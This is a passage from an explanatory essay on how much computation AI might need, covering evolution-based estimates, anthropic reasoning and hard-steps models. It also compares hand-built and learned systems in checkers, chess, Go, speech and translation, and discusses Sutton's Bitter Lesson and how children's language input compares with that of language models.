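Cotra's 10^41 is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^41, but this is partly a coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom assumed far more neurons, but for their low end they assigned each neuron only 1 FLOP per second, compared with about 33 for a neuron in Cotra's worm. If they had used 33, their low end would have been 10^43.

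The largest known training run of 2026 used nearly 10^27 FLOP, about a hundred trillion times less than Cotra's estimate. The computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach the estimate in 20 years. But much of that growth came from spending, which rose 3.5-fold a year. If spending kept rising that fast for 20 more years, a training run would become 80 billion times as expensive. If spending stayed constant and the computing available for the same money kept growing by 49 per cent a year, reaching the estimate would take about 80 years.

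### A world for the worms

Both estimates cover only what happens inside nervous systems. An evolutionary search also has to test its creatures in some environment. Natural evolution had a physical one, but simulating one would take additional computing.

Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main attempts to correct for this. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, argued that a rerun would need a complex environment, simulated bodies to connect the brains to it, and a space of possible brain designs as rich as the one evolution searched. Lin thought the environment could account for a significant share of the computing but didn't estimate how much.

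The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested two existing simulations for comparison. The recommended hardware for the video game *Minecraft* can do about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, so running it for 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A detailed model of the Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible next to the 10^41 FLOP for the worms' brains. But a *Minecraft* world has room for only a few players. If each of the 10^21 worms needed surroundings that took as much computing as one copy of the game, the surroundings would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, and the computing for the brains would be negligible in comparison.

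If the simulated environment received as much computing as the brains, or 10^25 FLOP per second, each square metre of the Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second. That is plenty for the landscape of a video game, but it amounts to only 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm, which doesn't allow much detail in the surrounding soil. Nobody knows how much detail evolution needs, so nobody can say whether simulating the environment would add a few per cent to Cotra's figure or multiply it by millions.

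The highest estimate comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose, who proposed simulating life atom by atom. Ten billion people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, come to 10^44 atoms. At one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP. This is too low for an atom-by-atom simulation, because real molecular simulations need vastly more than one operation per atom per second. The estimate is also relevant only if intelligence depends on the position of every atom.

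The researcher Ege Erdil avoided the question of detail by asking how much computation the Earth's energy supply could support:

1. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules from the sun each year.
2. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the yearly energy would be enough for about 10^47 erasures.
3. The Earth's surface is about 100 times as warm as that, which raises the minimum and removes two orders of magnitude.
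4. One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three more.
5. Real physical systems are far less efficient than the limit, which removes four or five.
6. Most of the energy plays no part in evolution, which removes another two or three.

Erdil estimated about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt converted energy to computation at the rate of a human body or a human brain, and got 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP respectively. The energy supply is well measured, but the choice of conversion rate changed the answer by more than four orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt also point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. An energy budget can therefore limit how much computing happened on Earth without limiting how much a simulation of it would need.

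### What an engineer could leave out

Other corrections lower the estimate, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so it spreads only if its benefits outweigh these disadvantages. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Much of selection also acted on unrelated traits, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites.

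An engineer could choose a fitness function that rewards only intelligence and could arrange the tests in order of difficulty, which nature did only by accident. The search could avoid the always-fatal mutations that nature keeps producing, and could use the results of one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones. The tests could also be short and abstract. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of programs that prove theorems in a purely mathematical world. Judging a creature on a few such problems might take far less computing than simulating its brain for a lifetime.

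These are good reasons to expect a large reduction in computing, but Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for calculating it. They wrote that, for all anyone knew, it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Those extremes would reduce Cotra's estimate to anywhere from 10^36 FLOP, a billion times the largest run of 2026, to 10^16, less than Krizhevsky and his colleagues used for AlexNet in 2012. That range is too wide to support the premise that computers will soon be fast enough. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the reduction would be large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

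The savings may also work against each other. Abstract tests that need little computing are the most likely to reward a trick instead of the ability the engineer wants, as many evolutionary experiments have shown. Even a perfect test gives only one score per trial, so an engineered search would still get little information from each creature.

### Was evolution lucky?

All these figures assume that a single rerun of evolution would be enough. Evolution did produce human intelligence on Earth, but people could not have found anything else. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that human-level intelligence arises on most planets with life to the possibility that it arises on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, all evolved observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so finding this on Earth does not show which possibility is true. This is an observation selection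 effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be observed only under conditions that allow observers to exist.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence is evidence in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. Each person wakes alone in a numbered room. One of them, who knows all this, then learns that her room is one of the first ten.

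Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she reasons as if she were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. Before she learns her room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone wakes in a room either way. Learning that her room is one of the first ten makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone created after heads is in those rooms, compared with only 1 per cent of those created after tails.

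Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence is also evidence for whichever outcome creates more people. Before she learns her number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads. Learning her number shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, so she ends up thinking the two are equally likely.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, which favors hypotheses that imply more observers, the existence of humans is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is not extremely rare. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there are about 10^1000 times as many observers as there would be if it were extremely rare. Even if all other evidence made extreme rarity a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against one cent that intelligence isn't that rare. Few people would accept that a fact about biology can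 follow almost entirely from their own existence. The assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if there was any chance of that to begin with. These are good reasons not to base the case for AI on this assumption.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the mere fact that humans evolved shows nothing about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, at least if we treat ourselves as randomly drawn from all evolved intelligent beings. All such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. Other evidence can still count, such as whether intelligence also evolved outside our own ancestry, because observers could exist without finding it there.

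### Crows and octopuses

This is why convergent evolution, in which separate lines of descent evolve the same ability, matters here. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

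If getting from a simple worm to a tool-using animal needed extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising to find that several lines had done it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this part of the path was probably not extremely hard. The evidence does have gaps:

- The common ancestor already had neurons, and perhaps some less visible feature that made later intelligence possible. Producing that ancestor could have taken any amount of luck.
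- The brains of crows and octopuses may work in ways that can't develop into human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can't develop into a general reasoner.
- No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. That is weak evidence that the last stretch is hard, though, because the first species to get there may stop others from following. Humans have wiped out many species and already occupy the position of dominant tool-user.

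In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that most planets never produce intelligence. He saw no obvious reason for intelligence to take about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. If it usually took much less time, observers would tend to appear early in their planet's life. Humans appeared late, so Carter inferred that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

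Suppose that intelligence needs n hard steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than the planet's habitable life. The chance of completing them all within a time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. Humans took about 4.4 billion years, and the Earth will probably be habitable for about 5.5 billion in total. Of the planets that succeed at all, the share that succeed at least as early as the Earth did is therefore:

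(4.4 ÷ 5.5)^n

For seven hard steps, this probability is 21 per cent, the figure the economist Robin Hanson published in 1998. For 100 steps, it is about one in five billion. The Earth's history is therefore very unlikely to include hundreds of hard steps. But the calculation doesn't limit how improbable any one step was, because a planet where that step never happened would have nobody to record its absence.

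The evidence is consistent with intelligence being very rare in the universe, but it suggests that much of the difficulty of evolving it came before the first nervous systems. This supports the argument from problem difficulty, because engineers don't have to create living cells, though the support is weaker if the difficulty lies in getting from the intelligence of crows to that of people.

Erdil also estimated how much Cotra's figure should rise to allow for the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky. In Hanson's model of alien civilisations, only about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space. Repeating evolution on that many planets would add 20 orders of magnitude, but one long run is more likely to succeed than many short ones with the same total length. If there are six hard steps, the chance of success grows with the sixth power of the run's length,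 so a run about 2,000 times as long makes up for odds of one in 10^20. With three steps, it would have to be about five million times as long. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which gives a range of 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. The correction could also be zero if the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared in the past ten million years, because they would then probably have come after the last hard step, which the model puts about 300 million years ago.

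### A limit on one route

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole method. He argues in a dialogue with real and invented forecasters, including one who calculated around 2006 that evolution had used about 10^43 operations and concluded that human-level AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky replies that a human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when computers can draw that much, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He thinks they use computation just as differently, so the amount evolution used can't be used to estimate how much engineers will need.

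Yudkowsky also argues that anyone could have predicted that the estimate would be too high. Copying evolution appealed mainly to people who had no idea how to design a mind. Knowledge of better methods tends to grow and seldom disappears, so the most efficient known way to build AI needs less computing over time.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism misses the purpose of Cotra's report. The report estimates when one brute-force route will become affordable. By then somebody may have succeeded by that route "or any cheaper route", so the estimate is a soft upper limit on how long AI will take. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky had already agreed that nobody was likely to build AI by the report's brute-force training. But Cotra projected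 that matching the computation of all animals in history would be affordable by 2100, and this was one of Karnofsky's reasons for putting the chance of transformative AI by then at two in three.

Karnofsky is right to treat the figure for evolution as an upper limit. The comparison with 20 watts shows that it is a poor central forecast, but doesn't refute it as an upper limit, because evolution is a method that has worked at least once and a supply of 20 watts is not a method for building anything. Yudkowsky objected to the idea of an upper limit because the method behind the calculation might not work at all. He suspected that the design of the GPT models, scaled up and trained with the techniques of 2021, would level off at about the ability of GPT-4. Later models went far beyond GPT-4, though partly through reinforcement learning added after pretraining. His objection concerns Cotra's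 estimates for learning. The doubts about the evolution estimate concern luck and the environment, and they are serious enough that a cautious upper limit would have to be well above 10^41.

The figure had little influence on Cotra's forecast. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, she gave it a weight of 10 per cent. She gave a combined weight of 65 per cent to her estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, which ranged from about 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, considers about twenty years too late. He finds that removing the highest and lowest anchors barely changes the result. The main error was in how fast better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. Cotra assumed efficiency would improve by about 30 per cent a year, but it roughly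 tripled each year. Yudkowsky had predicted an error in this direction, although he expected it to come from a new kind of AI rather than from faster progress with neural networks.

The models of 2026 do research-level mathematics after training on about a hundred-trillionth of the computing in Cotra's evolutionary estimate, though they still fall short of people at some ordinary office work. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 10^41 FLOP, which is a loose upper limit on what one very inefficient route might require, not a measure of what learning needs. The estimate depends on how lucky evolution was and how detailed a simulated world its creatures would need.

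## Which route won when they tried the same task?

Researchers have built notable checkers programs by all three routes, and the hand-programmed one was by far the strongest. In chess, Go, speech recognition and translation, systems that learned eventually overtook those built on hand-written knowledge, although most of the winners kept some hand-written parts.

The three checkers programs choose their moves the same way. They look some moves ahead, score each position they reach, and assume that each side will pick its best moves. People wrote this search by hand in every case. The programs differ in how they got their evaluation function, the formula that scores a position.

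### Samuel's learner

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described his checkers program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Its evaluation function added up features of the position, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied 38 features, many of them loosely related to what checkers experts look for. The program used 16 at a time, set their weights itself, and replaced the least useful ones. Samuel had tried scoring schemes that ignored the usual checkers concepts, but none worked.

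The program could correct its weights without a teacher, because a score that looks several moves ahead is more reliable than one based on the current position alone. Suppose the program scores its position at +2, and one move later its look-ahead gives +6. The earlier score was probably too low, so the features that had counted in the program's favour should get more weight. The program recorded how often each feature had pointed in the same direction as the correction, and set the weights from that record.

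Samuel fixed the weight the program gave to being ahead in pieces. Otherwise the program could have learned to base its scores only on a feature that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Its scores would then always have been consistent with each other without measuring who was winning.

After 28 practice games, opponents called Arthur Samuel's checkers program "a better-than-average player". The training took eight to ten hours on an IBM 704. A later version beat Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut, in 1962. But Chellapilla and Fogel add in *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise* (2001) that Nealey won a rematch and that the program later lost eight games in a row to the world champion and the title challenger.

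### Chinook

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in 1989. Its evaluation function had about two dozen main components, whose weights the team tuned by hand over five years. By 1992 Chinook typically searched at least 19 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. It also had a library of openings and a table of perfect endgame results, which a program had calculated by working backwards from finished games. In 1994 the table covered 148 billion positions.

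Even in this program, calculation sometimes replaced hand-written knowledge. About half of the evaluation function's serious errors came from one kind of exchange, in which a player gives up one piece and then captures two. A rule for recognising this exchange had to consider 28 of the 32 squares, and the team's attempts to write one repeatedly failed. The team instead had a program search eight million simplified patterns and store the answer to each as a single binary digit.

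Chinook's main opponent was Marion Tinsley, who had lost only five games between 1950 and 1992. Tinsley won their 1992 match by four games to two, with 33 draws. The first six games of their 1994 rematch were draws, then Tinsley withdrew because of illness and Chinook took the title. The rematch didn't settle which was better, but Chinook lost only one of its 152 games against masters and grandmasters in 1994 and 1995. In 2007, Schaeffer's group proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

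The team had also tried to set Chinook's weights with neural networks and genetic algorithms, but hand tuning gave better results. Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila later found that learned weights could compete with the hand-tuned ones (*Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program*, 2001). Their method, like Samuel's, corrects earlier scores using later ones.

### Blondie24

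Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel evolved a neural network that became known as Blondie24, after one of its online usernames. They began with 15 random networks, each with 5,046 weights and other parameters. In every generation, each network produced one offspring with random changes to all its parameters. Each of the 30 networks then started five games against randomly chosen opponents. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −2, and the 15 networks with the most points survived. The search ran for 840 generations, or 126,000 games, and took six months on a personal computer with a 400-megahertz processor.

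People supplied the rules, the search and the layout of the network, which had separate units for overlapping square sections of the board. They also wired the difference in pieces between the two sides directly to the output. The program had to discover everything else from total scores, without being told which games it had won.

Chellapilla and Fogel measured its strength with a standard rating system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

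expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should get 91 per cent of the points in their games. Blondie24 earned a rating of about 2,046 in 165 online games against people. That made it an "expert", one class below master, and put it ahead of 99.61 per cent of the site's rated players. Chinook's rating was 2,814. If the two rating scales match, Blondie24 would get about 1 per cent of the points in games against Chinook.

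Some of Blondie24's strength came from its hand-written search. To find out how much, Chellapilla and Fogel played it against a program that only counted pieces, with both looking eight moves ahead. Blondie24 won ten games, lost one and drew three, which implies a lead of about 400 rating points. The search and piece count alone would have earned a rating of roughly 1,650, and evolution added the rest. When both programs had equal time instead, which let the simpler one look further ahead, Blondie24 won eight games and lost two. This is weaker evidence, since two equally strong programs would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in nine.

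| | Samuel's learner | Chinook | Blondie24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation function | learned weights for hand-written features | hand-written features with hand-tuned weights | evolved neural network |
| Computing | 8 to 10 hours of training on an IBM 704 | 16 fast processors during play in 1994, plus years of endgame calculations | six months of evolution on one personal computer |
| People supplied | rules, search, 38 features | rules, search, features, weights, openings | rules, search, piece count, network layout |
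| Strength | better than average | world champion | expert |

The comparison is unfair because the projects differed in computing power and aims. Samuel's ten hours of computing, at roughly 40,000 instructions per second, came to about 1.4 billion instructions. Blondie24's six months came to about five million times as many processor cycles. Schaeffer's team used whatever would win, while Chellapilla and Fogel deliberately left out human expertise. Chinook's success shows that hand-written knowledge and deep search can be enough for a game with simple rules. Blondie24 shows that evolution can produce an expert evaluation function from very little prior knowledge, though slowly.

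### Deep Blue's chips and Deep Blue's knowledge

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in May 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that the computer's 480 special chips together examined an average of 126 million positions per second in longer searches. The chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and people had written and weighted most of these by hand.

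Deep Blue's treatment of rooks shows the level of detail. A rook is more useful on a file, or column of squares, where no pawn blocks it. For each side, Deep Blue had a table of 192 values for a rook's file, one for each combination of five facts, such as how close the file was to the centre. If a rook was behind a pawn that might capture an enemy pawn and so leave the file, another rule gave the rook about half the value of an unblocked file. This rule was critical in the second game of the match.

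Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue by 4 to 2 in 1996. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but it judged the search good enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation function. A grandmaster, with help from three others, prepared about 4,000 opening positions. Learning played only a minor part, when the team used an automatic tool to find that the hand-tuned weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low and raised them before the match.

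### AlphaZero and the end of hand-written evaluation

Hand-written rules of thumb failed in Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found any that worked, so programs had to learn. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games and then from games against itself, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned without human games.

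AlphaZero uses a single neural network that takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 10 per cent. The program explores, say, 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. If 400 of these start with that move, the search has rated it more highly than the network did, and training adjusts the network's parameters to bring the move's probability closer to 50 per cent. After the game, training also moves the network's estimates for the positions closer to the actual result. The improved network makes later searches better, and their results are used to train it further.

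*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a champion chess program with a hand-written evaluation function. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected that the conditions handicapped Stockfish, which had little memory for storing results and a fixed minute for each move. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a larger match with normal time limits and stronger hardware for Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. Counting draws as half, it scored 57 per cent, which corresponds to a rating lead of only about 50 points, but it examined a thousand times fewer positions per second than Stockfish.

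AlphaZero trained for nine hours on chess and overtook Stockfish after four. These short times depended on a lot of hardware. VentureBeat reports that 5,000 of Google's special chips generated the practice games, so one chip would have needed about five years to do the same work. The same method beat the best program in shogi (Japanese chess) after 12 hours of training, and beat AlphaGo Zero in Go after 13 days.

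Stockfish's developers then added a learned evaluation function of their own in August 2020. It is a neural network that runs fast enough on an ordinary processor, because a move changes only a few of its inputs and the program can update the earlier calculation instead of repeating it. The network added around 100 rating points at that time, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*. For a while the program still used the hand-written function when one side was well ahead in pieces. The developers removed that function in August 2023, when it was about 250 rating points weaker than the network, according to documentation posted on Lichess. A gap of that size would give the network about 81 per cent of the points in a match between the two.

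Stockfish still searches the way earlier hand-written chess programs did, with many later refinements. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Leela Chess Zero, an open project that copied AlphaZero's method, provided billions of the positions used to train Stockfish 14. In chess, then, learning came out ahead at judging positions, while hand-written code is still used to choose which positions to examine.

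### From phonetic rules to networks

Speech recognition needs knowledge that people use without being able to state it. Between 1971 and 1976, the Pentagon's research agency funded systems to understand spoken sentences drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. HWIM, from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, combined separate modules of hand-written knowledge about sounds, words and grammar, and misunderstood 56 per cent of its test sentences. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, misunderstood 5 per cent. Its builders had merged all the permitted sentences and their pronunciations into a single network of about 15,000 states, and the program searched this network for the path that best matched the sound.

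Harpy had an easier test than HWIM. At each point in a sentence, Harpy's grammar allowed an average of 33 possible next words, compared with nearly 200 for HWIM. People had also written Harpy's grammar and pronunciations, so its win was mainly a success for search.

Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM went further and learned most of the knowledge from recordings and text. It chose the words with the highest value of:

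probability of the sounds given the words × probability of the words

Suppose a recording has a probability of 0.002 if the speaker said "wreck a nice beach" and 0.001 if the speaker said "recognise speech". If the first phrase occurs once in a billion phrases and the second once in a million, multiplying each phrase's two probabilities gives 2 × 10^−12 and 10^−9, so "recognise speech" is 500 times more probable. The probabilities of the recording came from a hidden Markov model, which treats each word as a chain of hidden states, with a probability for each sound a state can produce and for each move to another state. Training adjusts these numbers to make the recorded speech more probable.

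US government evaluations of speech recognition in the 1980s and 1990s gave every group the same recordings, and statistical systems became dominant. In 1988 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, a statistical system with a vocabulary of 997 words, was tested on speakers it had not trained on. It got 4 per cent of words wrong with a grammar that ruled out most word sequences, and 29 per cent wrong without a grammar.

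Telephone conversations were much harder. The figures below come from a single government test set, so they are comparable:

| System | Year | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical system | 2011 | 23.6% |
| Same system with a neural network for the sounds | 2011 | 16.1% |
| Microsoft's combination of several neural networks | 2016 | 5.8% |
| Professional transcribers | 2016 | 5.9% |

In 2011, Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft changed only the part of a speech recognizer that matched sounds to the states of its hidden Markov model. They kept the model itself and the pronunciation dictionary. The change was a good test of learning because nearly everything else stayed the same. Later systems dropped the dictionary too and learned to turn sound directly into text.

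### Translation took longer

Systran, a translation system that the US Air Force began using around 1970, relied on large hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules. In the late 1980s, IBM's speech researchers began applying their formula to translation. Their system, Candide, learned from about two million pairs of sentences from the English and French records of the Canadian parliament.

In a 1993 government evaluation, people rated French-to-English translations by Candide and Systran from 0 to 1. Candide scored higher for fluency, at 0.58 to 0.54. Systran, which had twenty years of hand-written rules, scored higher for preserving the meaning, at 0.74 to 0.67, and that matters more than fluency.

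By 2005 the statistical systems had far more text and computing. In that year's government evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, Google's system scored 0.51 and Systran's 0.11 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with human ones. BLEU exaggerates the gap because it gives rule-based systems such as Systran's lower ratings than human judges do. But in 2007 Google replaced Systran, which it had been using for most languages on its website, with its own statistical system. In 2016 Google switched to neural networks. Human raters found that these reduced translation errors by an average of 60 per cent on several major language pairs.

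The knowledge in these learned systems still came from people. Translators had written the sentence pairs in their work for parliaments and newspapers, and nobody had to turn their skill into rules.

### What Sutton claimed

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of modern reinforcement learning, concluded from work on chess, Go, speech and computer vision that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which always helps at first and is satisfying, but that progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from methods that use much more computing.

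Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computing. A researcher who plans for today's computers has to use human knowledge to improve the results, but much more computing becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that can keep using the added computing. He recommends building in only methods that can discover knowledge, and leaving out what people have already discovered.

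In the essay's examples, "search" means looking ahead through possible moves, as Deep Blue did. Sutton doesn't mention evolution, but evolutionary search would, like learning, be one of the methods he says win, because more computing lets it test more variants. The essay therefore gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The case for learning has to rest on how little information an evolutionary search gets from each trial.

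Deep Blue combined search with knowledge of chess, so Sutton oversimplifies when he describes it as a win for a simpler, search-based approach over researchers who relied on an understanding of the game. The writer and physicist Michael Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid in his notes on Sutton's essay and quotes its rule about rooks and pawns. Campbell and colleagues support him, calling both the search and the complex evaluation function critical to the result. Chinook was also a hybrid. But the later history of chess fits Sutton's argument well, because Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function helped for years and then became a handicap.

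Nielsen also objects that "ultimately" could mean 5 years or 100, so nobody can use the lesson to decide what to do now. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, but admits that he has no evidence. A rough calculation supports him. Even at a tenth of their top speed, AlphaZero's 5,000 chips would have performed about 1.5 × 10^21 operations in nine hours. The fastest computer of 1997 did about 10^12 per second and would have needed nearly 50 years to do the same work, so anyone who wanted to beat Kasparov in that decade was right to consult grandmasters.

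### How much did people still build in?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week, in a blog post called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved into designing the networks and preparing the data. The image networks of the time applied the same small detectors at every point of a picture, because their designers knew that a cat is a cat wherever it appears. Brooks also pointed to the human work and electricity this approach required.

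Sutton concedes that image networks have some built-in structure, such as repeated detectors, and a 2020 experiment at Google tested how much it matters. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers, which don't have those detectors, to recognise pictures. With about a million training images, the transformers did slightly worse than comparable networks that had the detectors. With 300 million, they did as well or better. This fits the pattern Sutton describes, because the designers' knowledge had been a substitute for data and stopped being useful once there was enough data. Brooks's point about data is harder to answer, because people had taken the 300 million pictures and written much of the text used to label them.

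The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a similar objection in 2018, before Sutton's essay appeared. Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. Marcus replied that people had built a great deal into it, above all the tree search, which it did not learn. It also had the exact rules, so it could try out any sequence of moves without error. Its network had a layout first developed for Go, where the rules are the same all over the board.

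Marcus is right that AlphaZero was no blank slate. How much this matters for Sutton's argument depends on how well such programs play when designers remove that kind of knowledge. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. AlphaZero did not, but *Learning to Play* notes that it was slightly stronger. The same layout also worked for chess, where pawns move in only one direction. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero by learning to predict the consequences of moves instead of using the rules to look ahead. All these programs still used tree search, but search is one of the two general methods that Sutton wants people to build in.

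### The examples he left out

Sutton's choice of examples matters because all four are tasks for which people could not write good enough rules but could provide either a perfect simulator or a huge number of recordings or pictures. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. If such things don't count as AI because hand-written methods work well for them, Sutton's lesson is partly true by definition.

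A calculator's method for multiplication is always right and needs very little computing, so more computing power can't improve on it. Nielsen adds the example of factoring whole numbers into primes, where better methods devised by people have contributed far more than faster computers.

Learning alone also handles some scientific problems badly. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who said that some calculations in particle physics were almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning until researchers built in the symmetries of the equations. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and listed protein folding among the fields where combining such knowledge with learning had brought rapid progress. Protein-folding systems have since come to rely less on built-in knowledge. AlphaFold 2 (2020) had rules about rotation in space built into its network, but AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped most of them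 and instead trained on randomly rotated examples.

The lesson is therefore a good guide for tasks where the knowledge is too vast or vague to write down and examples or simulations are plentiful. Common sense is such a task, as Cyc's builders discovered. The lesson is a poor guide where people already have an exact method, or where data is so scarce that a system fails without a built-in symmetry.

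### Do language models fit the lesson?

Sutton has doubts about whether large language models are the best confirmation of his essay, although many people see them that way because they improved so steadily with more computing. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive amounts of computing, but said that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected that they would reach the limits of the available text and that systems learning from their own experience would overtake them. Earlier that year he had made the case for such systems in an essay with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero.

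By this standard, a model that imitates text resembles the first AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games. The comparison is partly fair, but it goes further than the original argument. The 2019 essay warned against building in knowledge by hand, because this takes researchers' time and complicates their methods. Pretraining does neither, and the same simple method works for any text.

The models of 2026 also no longer learn only from text. After pretraining, they are trained further with reinforcement learning, which has enabled them to help solve problems that no human text had answered. This supports Sutton's emphasis on experience but goes against his view that language models are the wrong place to start. AlphaGo's successors could stop using human games because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas most questions people ask a language model have no rules that determine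 the right answer.

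## Do learning machines learn as children do?

Language models learn from what people have written, much as children learn from what people say to them. Turing guessed that a child's brain starts with little built-in mechanism, and that teaching a machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. A short program is indeed enough to start a language model, but the model then needs far more words than any child hears. That gap is one reason to doubt that a child's brain starts with so little.

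### Words and binary digits

Children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, and a 12-year-old has typically heard no more than that. Leading models train on trillions of words, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reports. Even one trillion is 10,000 times the child's total:

10^12 ÷ 10^8 = 10^4

The psychologist Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on the child. The table adds three models, with word counts for Chinchilla and Qwen3 based on an assumed three words for every four tokens.

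| Learner | Words heard or read | Multiple of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 who hears little speech | 6 million | 0.06 |
| Child of 5 who hears a lot | 60 million | 0.6 |
| Keen reader of 20 | 400 million | 4 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 200 billion | 2,000 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) | 27 trillion | 270,000 |

At a million words a month, a person would need more than two million years to hear what Qwen3 read.

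These figures measure the amount of text, whereas Turing was estimating the work of teaching. Nobody has to read the text to the machine, most of its writers wrote it for other readers, and the maker can copy the trained model at almost no cost. A language model may therefore need fewer teachers' hours per pupil than a child does. But Turing's guess fails as an estimate of how much a machine learns from each sentence.

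Turing also underestimated the size of the adult machine, at least as people have built it so far. He allowed 10^9 binary digits for a program that could play the imitation game. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games in which each questioner chatted with a person and a model at the same time. Questioners took Meta's Llama 3.1, instructed to play a particular character, for the human 56 per cent of the time. At 16 binary digits each, that model's 405 billion parameters come to about 6.5 × 10^12 digits, or 6,500 times Turing's allowance. This is only an upper limit on what the game requires, because the same parameters also store knowledge of law, chemistry and programming languages that few questioners ask about.

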